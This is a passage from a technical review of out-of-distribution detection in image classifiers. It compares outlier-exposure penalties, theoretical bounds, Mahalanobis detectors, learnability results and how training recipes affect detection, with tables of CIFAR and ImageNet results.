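| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | 87.35% | 72.57% | 79.03% | 41.96% → 6.63% | 32.45% → 3.61% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | 87.35% | 80.51% | 83.67% | 41.96% → 11.60% | 32.45% → 19.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 55.95% | 45.48% | 48.14% | 74.63% → 22.29% | 67.42% → 13.47% |
| CIFAR-100, TIN-597 | 55.95% | 46.25% | 50.00% | 74.63% → 26.88% | 67.42% → 26.87% |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | 74.84% | 74.75% | 73.31% | 58.23% → 53.62% | 51.94% → 59.73% |

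Both penalties lowered OOD accuracy in all the CIFAR experiments, by 3.7 to 14.8 points. On these datasets, TIN-597 lowered accuracy less than ImageNet-RC did but also improved detection less, which looks like a simple trade-off between the two.

Other methods fit that pattern less neatly, and the accuracy lost for a given amount of detection is not fixed. A prior network, which predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities and also trains on outliers, reached an FPR95 of 4.28% and an OOD accuracy of 85.52% on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, beating the entropy penalty on both measures. With TIN-597, the same method did worse on both, with an FPR95 of 17.27% and an OOD accuracy of 79.23%.

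On ImageNet-200, training to flag outliers barely lowered accuracy on shifted inputs. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that accuracy "frequently collapses catastrophically" under slight noise, which fairly describes some CIFAR results but not these. Most of the detection benefit also disappeared, so the results don't show that the conflict goes away with larger images. The entropy penalty improved FPR95 by less than 5 points, and the energy penalty made it almost 8 points worse. The ImageNet experiments also used a different network design, so the comparison with CIFAR doesn't isolate the effect of the images.

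### Turning the penalty down

An engineer who dislikes this trade-off can give the outlier penalty a smaller weight λ. Zhang and colleagues varied λ for both penalties, using CIFAR-10 for the known classes and ImageNet-RC for the outliers. The table shows their results as accuracies, converted from error rates.

| Entropy penalty, λ | OOD accuracy | FPR95 | Energy penalty, λ | OOD accuracy | FPR95 |
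|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.45% | 35.15% | 0 | 90.45% | 20.57% |
| 0.0005 | 86.42% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 90.54% | 14.69% |
| 0.005 | 84.52% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 89.68% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 82.03% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 83.57% | 8.15% |
| 0.5 | 81.47% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 75.62% | 6.11% |

The sweep's numbers do not match the main results, although the stated settings are the same. Without outliers, OOD accuracy is 90.45% in the sweep and 87.35% in the main experiments. The main experiments used the largest weights in the table, 0.5 for entropy and 0.1 for energy. The entropy penalty lowered accuracy more in the main experiments, but the energy penalty lowered it more in the sweep. Comparisons within the sweep are still informative, but the two sets of results together do not show which penalty lowers accuracy less.

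The smallest energy penalty improved detection, lowering FPR95 from 20.57% to 14.69%, without reducing OOD accuracy, which rose by a negligible 0.09 points. This suggests that the extra fine-tuning did not cause the accuracy losses elsewhere, because this network was also fine-tuned and stayed just as accurate.

With the entropy penalty, the smallest weight gave almost all of the benefit, lowering FPR95 by nearly 27 points and accuracy by 4. A weight a thousand times larger lowered FPR95 by less than 3 further points and accuracy by another 5. A still smaller weight might have lowered FPR95 without reducing accuracy, as it did for energy, but the sweep does not go that low.

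The two weights are on different scales, so comparing the penalties at similar levels of detection is fairer. At an FPR95 of about 8%, the network with the entropy penalty had an OOD accuracy of 86.42%, and the one with the energy penalty had 83.57%. If an FPR95 of 14% or 15% is acceptable, a weak energy penalty is the better choice, at least among the settings in the table.

Part of the accuracy loss in the main results therefore comes from the choice of weight. Zhang and colleagues took the weights from the official code for each method. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen theirs to protect accuracy on ID images, but ID accuracy barely changes when accuracy on shifted images falls. To choose a better weight, an engineer needs to validate on shifted images and decide which shifts to include.

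### Which images suffer

The choice of shifts matters a great deal. The CIFAR-10-C benchmark applies fifteen corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, many of them harsher than the noise in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues report error rates for all fifteen in an appendix, and the table shows the corresponding accuracies for eight.

| Corruption | No outliers | Entropy penalty, ImageNet-RC | Entropy penalty, TIN-597 |
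|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 46.65% | 32.80% | 34.32% |
| Impulse noise | 55.93% | 29.07% | 43.51% |
| Glass blur | 57.65% | 18.01% | 48.04% |
| Frost | 81.98% | 68.22% | 75.36% |
| JPEG compression | 81.39% | 78.63% | 58.75% |
| Motion blur | 80.67% | 80.00% | 77.27% |
| Brightness | 94.91% | 94.18% | 94.49% |
| Contrast | 81.81% | 83.01% | 83.62% |
| Average of all fifteen | 76.36% | 67.58% | 70.00% |

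With ImageNet-RC, glass blur and three kinds of noise accounted for over 70% of the net loss in accuracy. Accuracy on glass-blurred images fell to 18%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Motion blur and brightness made little difference, and accuracy under changed contrast rose slightly. Averaging over corruptions hides this variation, and testing with Gaussian noise alone exaggerates the typical loss.

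The outlier set also affects which corruptions the classifier loses accuracy on. Training with TIN-597 lowered accuracy by about 10 points on glass blur, compared with 40 for ImageNet-RC. But it lowered accuracy by 23 points on JPEG compression, compared with only 3 for ImageNet-RC. The JPEG results were similar on CIFAR-100 with the energy penalty, where accuracy fell from 55.07% to 50.71% with ImageNet-RC and to 26.73% with TIN-597.

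Each outlier set may have its own fine texture, left by how its images were shrunk and stored. A network can reduce its penalty by treating that texture as a sign of an outlier, but it will then also lose confidence in a known object when a corruption produces a similar texture. This is a conjecture, and the error rates do not test it directly. It would explain why changing the outlier set shifts the loss of accuracy from glass blur to JPEG compression. It also fits the results on ImageNet-200, where the known images and the outliers come from the same collection and training with outliers changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Over the fifteen corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% without outliers, 42.9% with the entropy penalty and 41.5% with the energy penalty.

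Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, independently found that outlier training lowered accuracy on shifted images by more than 10%. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with the entropy penalty and TIN-597, and compared it with ordinary training over three runs. The shifted images included CIFAR-10-C and photographs of the same classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, so the loss is not limited to artificial corruption.

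Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues also saw ID accuracy fall noticeably, so some of the loss on shifted images may reflect a classifier that was worse at its task overall. The training procedure could explain the difference, since Li and colleagues used outliers throughout training, whereas Zhang and colleagues introduced both penalties only after the network had learned its classes. Detection improved on most of the new-class sets but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

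Li and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the training goal itself. They argue that a network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a large and varied set of images will generalise less well to shifted ones.

### An inequality between the two abilities

Zhang and colleagues turn a similar intuition into a theorem, which they call the sensitive-robust dilemma. For a classifier with K classes, it has the form

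G ≥ C − √2 × A − 2d

G is the average cross-entropy on shifted inputs, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. It is zero for a classifier that is always certain and correct. With natural logarithms, G is measured in nats.

A measures how far the classifier's predictions on new-class inputs are from uniform, which is the target of the entropy penalty. It is the average of √(L − log K) over those inputs, where L is the penalty's loss on each one. The smallest possible loss is log K, so A is zero when all these predictions are uniform. As A falls, the lower limit on G rises, which is the conflict in the theorem's name.

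The term d is the disparity discrepancy, a measure of how differently shifted and new-class inputs can affect classifiers of a given family. Its definition starts from the total variation distance between two predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The prediction for the deer from earlier, with probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, has a distance of 0.24 from a uniform prediction, and the prediction for the car in the sun has a distance of 0.66.

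The discrepancy d compares pairs of classifiers from the same family, such as all networks of one design. For each pair, we average the distance between their predictions over the shifted inputs, then subtract the same average over the new-class inputs. d is the largest difference that any pair can produce. If d is small, two networks that nearly agree about deer must also nearly agree about cars in snow.

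The constant C depends on the data and the family, but not on the classifier that comes out of training.

### How the proof works

The proof first uses Pinsker's inequality to bound how far the classifier's predictions can be from uniform. On each new-class input, this distance is at most √((L − log K)/2), where L is the detection loss. A classifier with a low detection loss therefore makes nearly uniform predictions about deer.

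Zhang and colleagues relate the trained classifier's predictions on deer to its predictions on cars in snow by introducing a reference classifier, the member of the family whose predictions are closest to uniform on both kinds of input together. For most neural networks this reference can be exactly uniform, since a network with only zeros in its final layer gives every class the same probability on any input. The trained classifier's predictions on deer are close to the reference's. If d is small, their predictions on cars in snow must also be close, so the trained classifier is nearly uniform there too.

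The last part of the proof shows that a prediction close to uniform has a high cross-entropy. If a photograph certainly shows a car, the true distribution puts all its probability on "car". With ten classes, that distribution has a distance of 0.9 from uniform, so a prediction close to uniform must be far from the true distribution. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality then implies that the cross-entropy is at least 2t − 1, where t is the distance between the prediction and the true distribution.

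For ten classes, labels that are certain and a perfect reference, these steps give C = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Suppose L exceeds its minimum by 0.02 nats on every new-class input and d is 0.1. Then √2 × A and 2d are both 0.2, so the average cross-entropy on shifted inputs must be at least 0.4 nats.

### Less confident, but not necessarily wrong

The theorem is about cross-entropy, while the experiments measured accuracy, which depends only on whether the right class has the highest probability. Suppose a ten-class network looks at a noisy photograph of a car and gives "car" a probability of 0.19 and each other class 0.09. This prediction is almost uniform, so its entropy-penalty loss is only 0.03 nats above the minimum. A network that gives "car" 0.91 would choose the same correct label, but its cross-entropy would be 0.09 nats instead of 1.66.

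The gap between the theorem and the experiments is wider than this example suggests. With ten classes and labels that are certain, the lower limit on G never exceeds 0.8 nats. A classifier that gave the right class a probability of 0.45 on every shifted input, and split the rest equally among the other nine, would have an average cross-entropy of about 0.8 nats and make no errors. So even a perfect detection loss and a discrepancy of zero would not imply a single misclassified image. More classes would not change this, because the limit for such labels is 1 − 2/K, which is always below one nat.

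Detection could be perfect too. If the network gave every class a probability of 0.10 on new-class inputs and gave the right class 0.19 on shifted inputs, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) would separate the two groups without error.

Real networks are unlikely to behave so neatly, and noise can more easily reverse a small gap between the top two logits. The gap is only 0.75 when the top two classes have probabilities of 0.19 and 0.09, but 4.5 when they have probabilities of 0.91 and 0.01. Noise that raises the lower logit by 1 would change the first prediction but not the second. Low confidence could plausibly lead to errors this way, but only if outlier training shrinks the gap more than it shrinks the effect of the noise, which the theorem does not assume. If training shrank every logit by the same factor, both would shrink equally and no label would change.

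### How small is the discrepancy?

Even as a claim about cross-entropy, the theorem is informative only when d is small. Cross-entropy can't be negative, so a lower limit of zero or less adds nothing. For ten classes with labels that are certain, the limit is zero or less whenever d is 0.4 or more, however good the detection loss. This is also true when d is zero if L is 0.32 nats or more above its minimum on every new-class input.

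In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues call the theorem's conditions mild. They defend this in the paper by arguing that new-class inputs can be anything outside the known classes, so some will closely resemble known and shifted images. They regard these lookalikes as the core challenge of detection, and point to methods that search for such outliers to train on. They also show images from large benchmarks in which a new class and a shifted known class are hard to tell apart.

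The discrepancy is an average over all shifted and all new-class inputs, so it can still be large even though some inputs of the two kinds look alike. If one animal photograph in ten could pass for a vehicle in bad weather, two networks could still agree about the other nine and disagree about the vehicles.

A more basic difficulty is that d can be large enough to reduce the lower limit to zero. A network with only zeros in its final layer always predicts the uniform distribution, so the distance between its predictions and any other network's is that other network's distance from uniform. This means d must be at least the difference between any network's average distance from uniform on shifted inputs and its average on new-class inputs. If a single network averaged 0.5 on vehicles in snow and 0.1 on animals, d would be at least 0.4, and the lower limit would be zero for every ten-class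 network in the family.

Assuming a small discrepancy therefore means assuming that no network in the family can be much more confident about shifted inputs than about new-class ones. This is very close to assuming the dilemma itself, because a network that handled both kinds of input well would violate the assumption. The theorem gives no independent reason to think that such a network is impossible.

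The theorem is more useful if the family includes only the networks that a particular training procedure is likely to produce. Whether the discrepancy d is small then depends on the specific images and methods, and experiments could check it. It may be small for glass-blurred photographs when the outliers come from ImageNet-RC, but not for photographs with changed contrast. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that d is small with arguments and example images, but they do not estimate d for their own networks.

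### The argument for energy detectors

The theorem uses the loss of the entropy penalty, and the energy penalty does not reward uniform predictions. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent leads to uncertain predictions all the same. For an outlier x with energy E(x) below the margin m_out, the gradient of the penalty is

2 × (m_out − E(x)) × [p₁∇f₁(x) + … + p_K∇f_K(x)]

where p₁ … p_K are the class probabilities and ∇f₁ … ∇f_K are the gradients of the logits with respect to the network's weights. Each logit counts in proportion to its probability, so training pushes hardest on the highest logit and closes the gap to the others.

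An outlier might start with the logits (6, 1, 0). If training could move each logit separately in small steps, the lower two would fall only to about 0.7 and −0.1 by the time the highest fell to 2. The energy would rise from −6.0 to −2.3, and the top probability would drop from 0.99 to 0.72. In a real network all the logits share weights, so they move in a less orderly way. Training also stops raising the energy once it reaches the margin, which may happen well before the probabilities are equal.

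Zhang and colleagues measured the average entropy of predictions on shifted images before and after training with the energy penalty. With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, it rose from 0.11 to 1.05 nats for CIFAR-10 (maximum 2.30) and from 0.92 to 3.39 nats for CIFAR-100 (maximum 4.61). So the energy penalty can make predictions on shifted images much less confident, even though it doesn't directly reward uniform predictions.

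The results with TIN-597 are harder to explain this way. Entropy rose only from 0.11 to 0.14 nats on CIFAR-10 and from 0.92 to 1.15 on CIFAR-100, yet OOD accuracy in the main experiments fell by 3.7 and 6.0 points. On CIFAR-100, entropy rose about ten times as much with ImageNet-RC as with TIN-597, but accuracy fell only about a third more, so greater uncertainty can't be the whole cause. With TIN-597, the energy penalty seems to have made the network wrong more often without making it much less confident, and a detector that relies on low confidence is unlikely to catch such errors.

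### Detectors with a separate output

The theorem applies to detectors that assess an input's familiarity from the same probabilities that determine its label. Zhang and colleagues say that it holds for these detectors whether or not training includes outliers, because its detection loss is measured on the new-class inputs that arrive in testing. A post-hoc detector does not reduce that loss, so the theorem's lower limit does not change. Their method, decoupled uncertainty learning, trains the network to signal unfamiliarity while keeping the overall uncertainty of its predictions steady.

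Other detectors have an extra output branch next to the class logits. Such a network can in principle flag a deer as an outlier without spreading its class probability evenly over car, truck and bus. Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis does not directly apply to these detectors, and that an account of how such networks learn features may be needed.

An extra output doesn't guarantee good detection, however. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added a third class for everything else, with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra output also usually shares most of its network with the classifier, so training it can still change the features the classifier needs to recognise a car in snow.

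## Does learning to ignore variation make a model worse at noticing the unfamiliar?

Engineers make a classifier robust by training it to ignore some differences between images. If every training photograph of a car also appears in blurred, recoloured and whitened copies with the same label, the network can lower its training loss by responding less to blur, colour and whiteness. But a detector relies on differences from the training photographs to identify unfamiliar images. A photograph of a deer in a snowstorm differs from them in both whiteness and subject, so a network that no longer responds to whiteness provides less evidence that the deer is new.

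*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) applies the distinction between semantic and covariate shift to an image's attributes. Training rewards a classifier for responding to semantic attributes, which determine the class, and ignoring covariate attributes, which do not. This can discard useful evidence of new classes, which in practice often have unusual covariate attributes, even though those attributes should in principle be irrelevant to detecting a new class. A network also cannot learn from the training labels which attributes would define a class it has never seen.

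### Cars, vans and snow sculptures

Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers. The first, c, measures body shape. It averages +1 for cars and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The second, u, measures whiteness. It averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 within each.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over feature directions, with each squared displacement from the nearest class centre divided by the variance in that direction. Near the car class, this gives

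D² = ((c − 1) / 0.25)² + (u / s)²

where s is the standard deviation of u. If both features are normally distributed, a threshold of D = 2.45 accepts 95% of known inputs.

A car in snow at (1, 3) has a distance of 3, so the detector flags it. Only about 0.3% of the training photographs are that far from the average whiteness. Engineers then add whitened and darkened copies of the training photographs, which raises s from 1 to 3. The car in snow is now one standard deviation from the centre. Nearly a third of the training images are at least that far out, so the detector accepts the car.

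The table adds four kinds of new-class input.

| Input | Position (c, u) | Distance before augmentation | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in snow (known class) | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Van | (0, 0) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Caravan | (0.5, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Snow sculpture of a car | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Toy car | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The van's shape is halfway between a car's and a truck's, so the detector flags it however much whiteness varies. The caravan differs moderately in both shape and whiteness. The detector originally flagged it because of the two differences together, but accepts it once whiteness counts for less.

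The snow sculpture has the same features as the car in snow, so any score computed from those features is the same for both. Augmentation makes the detector accept both images instead of flagging both, which corrects the false alarm on the car but causes the detector to miss the sculpture. Because the scores are equal, any threshold produces one of these two errors.

The toy car differs from a real one along a third dimension, physical size. Engineers often crop and zoom training photographs at random, which makes apparent size a poor clue to the class, so the network's features may not encode it. If they don't, the toy lies at the centre of the car class, and the detector treats it as a typical car.

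In this example, whether augmentation improves detection depends on the new classes. If they are all like vans, augmentation widens the gap between them and cars in snow, from 4 against 3 to 4 against 1, so generalisation and detection both improve. If they are like caravans or snow sculptures, the detector misses more of them. Style helps detect very different new classes, as Yang and colleagues found with textures and digits, and a robust network makes less use of style. This fits the OpenOOD v1.5 results, in which augmentation improved detection of near classes but often worsened detection of far ones.

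The example assumes that engineers fit the detector to the augmented images. If they fit it to the original photographs, s stays at 1 unless the network itself has changed. A robust network that shrinks u to a third of its former size makes no difference to this detector, because the displacement and the standard deviation shrink together. The same network would affect a nearest-neighbour detector that uses ordinary distance, which doesn't divide by the variance, and can improve how that detector handles the car in snow.

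### Features that merge different inputs

The toy car is an example of feature collapse, in which a network gives almost the same features to images that look clearly different. (The similar term "neural collapse" describes how the features of each training class contract towards a single point late in training.) Ordinary training does nothing to prevent feature collapse, because the loss depends on the logits for the training images. If size doesn't help to separate cars from trucks, the network can discard it without increasing the loss.

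Wang and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. They recorded the largest activation at each of four stages for several kinds of image. Photographs of house numbers produced very different activations from CIFAR-10 images in the early layers, but more similar ones later. The six CIFAR-10 classes left out of training produced nearly normal activations in the early layers and differed only in the later ones. Most detectors use the last layers, and by then some of the evidence that the house numbers are unfamiliar seems to have been lost. However, two images can have the same largest activation while their features differ in other ways.

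One remedy is to make the network preserve distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the features h(x) and h(x′) should satisfy

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound prevents collapse, because two different inputs must have different features. The upper bound stops a tiny change in the input from causing a huge change in the features. Two methods from 2020 encouraged this behaviour. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) penalised gradients that were too small or too large. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limited the size of the weights in a network with skip connections, and replaced the last layer with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

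A distance-preserving network would keep the toy car apart from real cars, but it would also keep a car in snow apart from the same car in sunshine. The last layer can still ignore whiteness when it assigns a label, so classification need not suffer, though a detector based on distance would again flag the car in snow. Distance between images is also a crude measure of how much their content differs. Brightening a photograph changes every pixel, while turning a car into a convertible may change only a few.

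Later work also adjusts the features of trained networks. Janiak and colleagues divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, which changes the vector's length but not its direction, and they choose β using only ID data. This often improves Mahalanobis detection, but it cannot recover information that the network has discarded. Because the network gives the toy car and the real car the same features, the adjustment cannot separate them.

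Their analysis also suggests how augmentation could harm detection. In one vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), the best detection came mainly from feature directions along which known images barely varied. A small displacement along such a direction is strong evidence of something new. If augmentation made the known images vary more along it, the same displacement would be weaker evidence.

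### When known and new inputs overlap

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study mathematically whether a better algorithm could solve the problem illustrated by the snow sculpture. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on labelled examples of known classes, approaches the best performance possible for its family of functions as the number of examples grows. It must do so for every combination of known-class and new-class distributions under consideration, at a rate that applies to all of them.

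They prove that detection is not learnable in this sense if known and new-class inputs can overlap. The result requires that some function in the family makes no errors on known inputs and that some function makes none on new ones. The second requirement is easy to meet, because a function that flags everything never misses a new class.

A numerical example shows why overlap is an obstacle. Suppose 20% of known inputs and 20% of new-class inputs fall in a region where the two look identical, and the system handles everything else perfectly. If 10% of deployment inputs come from new classes, accepting everything in the shared region causes errors on 2% of all inputs, and flagging everything there as new causes errors on 18%. If 90% come from new classes, the figures are reversed. The training data contain only known classes, so they are the same for both deployments. An algorithm that always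 accepts inputs in the region will be 16 points worse than the best choice in one of the two deployments, and one that flags a random half of the inputs there will be 8 points worse in both, however much training data either has.

The theorem therefore goes beyond the fact that identical inputs cannot be told apart, since the best possible performance already allows for unavoidable errors. The difficulty is that the training data don't show which errors to accept. An engineer can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance to accept 95% of known inputs, as FPR95 does. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on how common new classes are. Two possible new classes may overlap different parts of the known data, in which case the ranking that is best against one is not the best against the other.

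The theorem assumes that known inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it doesn't directly cover cars in snow. If a system must also accept shifted inputs, its wider range of known inputs is more likely to overlap with new classes. Feature collapse can also create overlap. A toy car and a real car may be easy to tell apart from their pixels, but if their features have collapsed together, a detector that uses those features receives the same input for both.

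Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when known and new inputs never overlap, if the functions have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected networks without overlap, they show that detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images of a fixed size meet this condition, but even a CIFAR-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so learning may still require an unrealistic amount of data.

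Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider existing theory too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive if uniform learnability is replaced with non-uniform learnability, which is less demanding. In the example of the shared region, though, the problem is missing information about deployment, and more known examples cannot supply it.

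Fang and colleagues say their theory supports detection when new images clearly differ from known ones in both class and style. Style helps detection most in this case, and a network trained to ignore style loses part of that advantage.

### Deciding what counts as style

All of this assumes that someone has divided the attributes into class and style. The training labels don't determine that division. If every car in the training photographs is full-sized, the label "car" fits equally well whether size is part of the class or irrelevant to it. Engineers who zoom the photographs at random have in effect decided that size is irrelevant. That may be the right decision for recognising a distant car, but the wrong one if the model should flag a toy car as unfamiliar.

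Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that no sharp line separates known classes from new ones. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which nobody can say how many grains must be removed from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. In one of their examples, the label "African bush elephant" may count as new to a network trained on the label "African elephant".

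They therefore measure how far an image is from the known data in class and in style. They start from the features of CLIP, a network that maps images and captions into a shared space, and train a transformation that splits the features into a semantic half and a covariate half. The training uses captions that differ only in the object or only in the style. The separation is workable, but it depends on the captions to define what counts as style.

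Long and colleagues sorted images from the large ImageNet collection into eight levels of each kind of shift and tested detectors on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Each further level of semantic shift raised MSP's AUROC by about 5.6 points on average, while each level of style shift lowered it by about 2 points. The worked example implies that style shift should raise AUROC, since a more unusual whiteness always increases the distance. Long and colleagues suggest that an unusual style makes it harder for the network to extract the semantic content. They saw many detectors improve with style shift only on computer-generated images, which included extreme styles such as paper cut-outs.

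A moderately unusual style can therefore make a new class harder to detect, while a very unusual style can make it easier. Robustness training might even improve detection in the moderate case, if it lets the network extract the object's semantic features despite the style.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

Many researchers have assumed that a better classifier is also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl and colleagues trace this assumption partly to a 2022 study by Vaze and others, which found a significant correlation between a network's accuracy on known classes and its ability to recognise new ones. One plausible reason is that a good classifier has learned more precisely what its classes look like. A simpler explanation is that detectors tend to confuse misclassified known images with new ones, and a good classifier misclassifies fewer images.

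Krumpl and colleagues measured the second effect. Averaged over their models, MSP had an AUROC of 90.72% when they compared new-class images with correctly classified known images, and 67.70% with misclassified ones. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two, so if both stayed fixed, a 5-point gain in accuracy would raise it by a little over 1 point. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored almost the same in both comparisons, so it would gain almost nothing.

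Wang and colleagues, including Vaze, later found that higher ID accuracy went with better detection on small datasets but worse detection on large ones. They compared only a few training methods, including Outlier Exposure, so differences between those methods could explain the pattern.

Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of training strategy by giving all 56 networks the same design, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet images. None of the strategies was intended to improve detection. The eight sets of new images ranged from classes similar to those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures.

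Up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was very weak, at −0.08. The decline in detection is easier to see in particular training recipes than in the overall trend.

### Training against small perturbations

Most of the networks below the original accuracy had undergone adversarial training, so the rising part of the curve mainly reflects its effects. This method slightly alters each training image in whatever way most increases the network's loss, and trains the network to give the right label anyway, which directly teaches it to ignore variation. Krumpl and colleagues included networks trained with different limits on the size of the alteration.

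In one series, the average AUROC over all detectors and test sets fell as the limit rose. It was 88.90% with a limit of 0, which amounts to ordinary training, 87.50% with 0.5, 85.99% with 1, 79.85% with 3 and about 74% with 5. Limits up to 0.1 made almost no difference, so models could gain a little robustness of this kind with almost no loss in detection.

ID accuracy also fell, from 75.90% to 56.15%, but the additional misclassified images explain only a small part of the loss in AUROC. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was about 10 points lower against misclassified images than against correctly classified ones. If this gap had stayed constant, a 20-point fall in accuracy would have lowered AUROC by about 2 points, but AUROC actually fell by 14 or 15. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training reduces the margins between logits, which would make it harder for logit-based detectors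 to distinguish ID from OOD images.

### The recipes that suffer most

Results varied widely between training recipes at accuracies above the original. The table gives the AUROC for nine of the networks, averaged over all 21 detectors and eight test sets.

| Training | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (adversarial limit of 0) | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 76.74% | 88.62% |
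| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.43% | 88.07% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.69% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.33% |

MixUp averages two training images and their labels, so a blend of a car and a truck is labelled "half car, half truck". CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion. The recipes in the last three rows come from two software libraries, timm and TorchVision, and combine several techniques to maximise accuracy. The network trained with TorchVision 2 was the most accurate of all 56, but it had the lowest AUROC of any network without adversarial training.

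A1 and A1h have almost identical accuracies but differ by 9 points in AUROC, so accuracy itself can't be the cause. Their confidence is very different, however. Krumpl and colleagues also report calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, which was 8.71% for A1, 43.78% for A1h and 41.27% for TorchVision 2. If a network is right 80% of the time, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most 20 points, so A1h's confidence on known images must be far too low. This would leave less room for new images to score lower. Low confidence isn't the whole explanation, since supervised contrastive learning, which trains a network to place images of the same class close together, had a calibration error of only 6.53% and an AUROC of 79.02%.

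Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compressed the networks' features and narrowed the range of their highest logits, which increased the overlap between known and new images. The worst losses in detection among the more accurate networks therefore need not come from learning to ignore style, because mixing labels instead teaches a network to be less certain about images that fall between its classes.

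The choice of detector mattered almost as much. Performance fell steeply at high accuracy for ReAct, which clips unusually strong activations, and for SCALE, which rescales activations. Both work best with the patterns of activation that ordinary training produces. GRAM declined very little, as did GEN, which uses the predicted probabilities. KLM, which also uses them, did not decline at all. However, SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, and KLM was among the weaker detectors.

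The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or testing each pairing separately.

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that the effect of MixUp also depends on the new images. On CIFAR-10, MixUp raised ID accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81% but lowered the energy score's average AUROC from 94.53% to 83.48% on images from six other datasets. They also trained networks on some classes of a dataset and tested them on other classes, mostly from the same or a closely related dataset. In these tests, MixUp raised the average AUROC slightly, from 90.34% to 90.59%. Wang and colleagues write that MixUp worsened results on both kinds of test,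 but their averages fell only on the first. This is what we would expect from the worked example if MixUp made the network less sensitive to differences in style between datasets, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

### Robustness and detection in the same networks

Krumpl and colleagues compare detection with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not on shifted ones. The rise and fall in their results is therefore a relationship between detection and ID accuracy, and provides little direct evidence about out-of-distribution generalisation.

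Some of their networks were trained with methods intended to improve robustness, and these lost much less detection performance than those trained with recipes designed to maximise accuracy. The clearest case is the network trained on both ordinary and stylised images, the latter being ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of various artworks so that texture and colour no longer indicate the class. Its average AUROC was within 0.3 points of ordinary training, which suggests that learning to ignore style does not seriously weaken detection. A network trained only on stylised images had an AUROC of 84.65%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was just 60.22%, so ordinary photographs were themselves unfamiliar to it.

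Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested generalisation and detection on the same networks in OpenOOD v1.5, where AugMix and PixMix raised accuracy on a test that included shifted images. In Krumpl and colleagues' results, AugMix improved average detection by 0.8 points and PixMix lowered it by 0.8. Each figure comes from one trained network, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

These averages can hide losses on particular kinds of new image, such as the fall in GradNorm's results on distant classes after PixMix training. An engineer who adds augmentation to make a classifier more robust would need to retest the detector on distant new classes as well as similar ones, since, by the reasoning in the worked example, detection can improve for vans and get worse for snow sculptures.

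## Can one set of features serve both purposes?

A system that meets an unfamiliar flower may have to flag it immediately and later learn to name it from labelled examples. Both tasks can use the same features. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan argue that detection improves when the images of each known class form a tight cluster, but that this makes new classes harder to learn. They conclude that a single feature space cannot do both jobs well.

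By generalisation they mean this kind of transfer to new classes, not accuracy on shifted inputs.

### How the features of a class collapse

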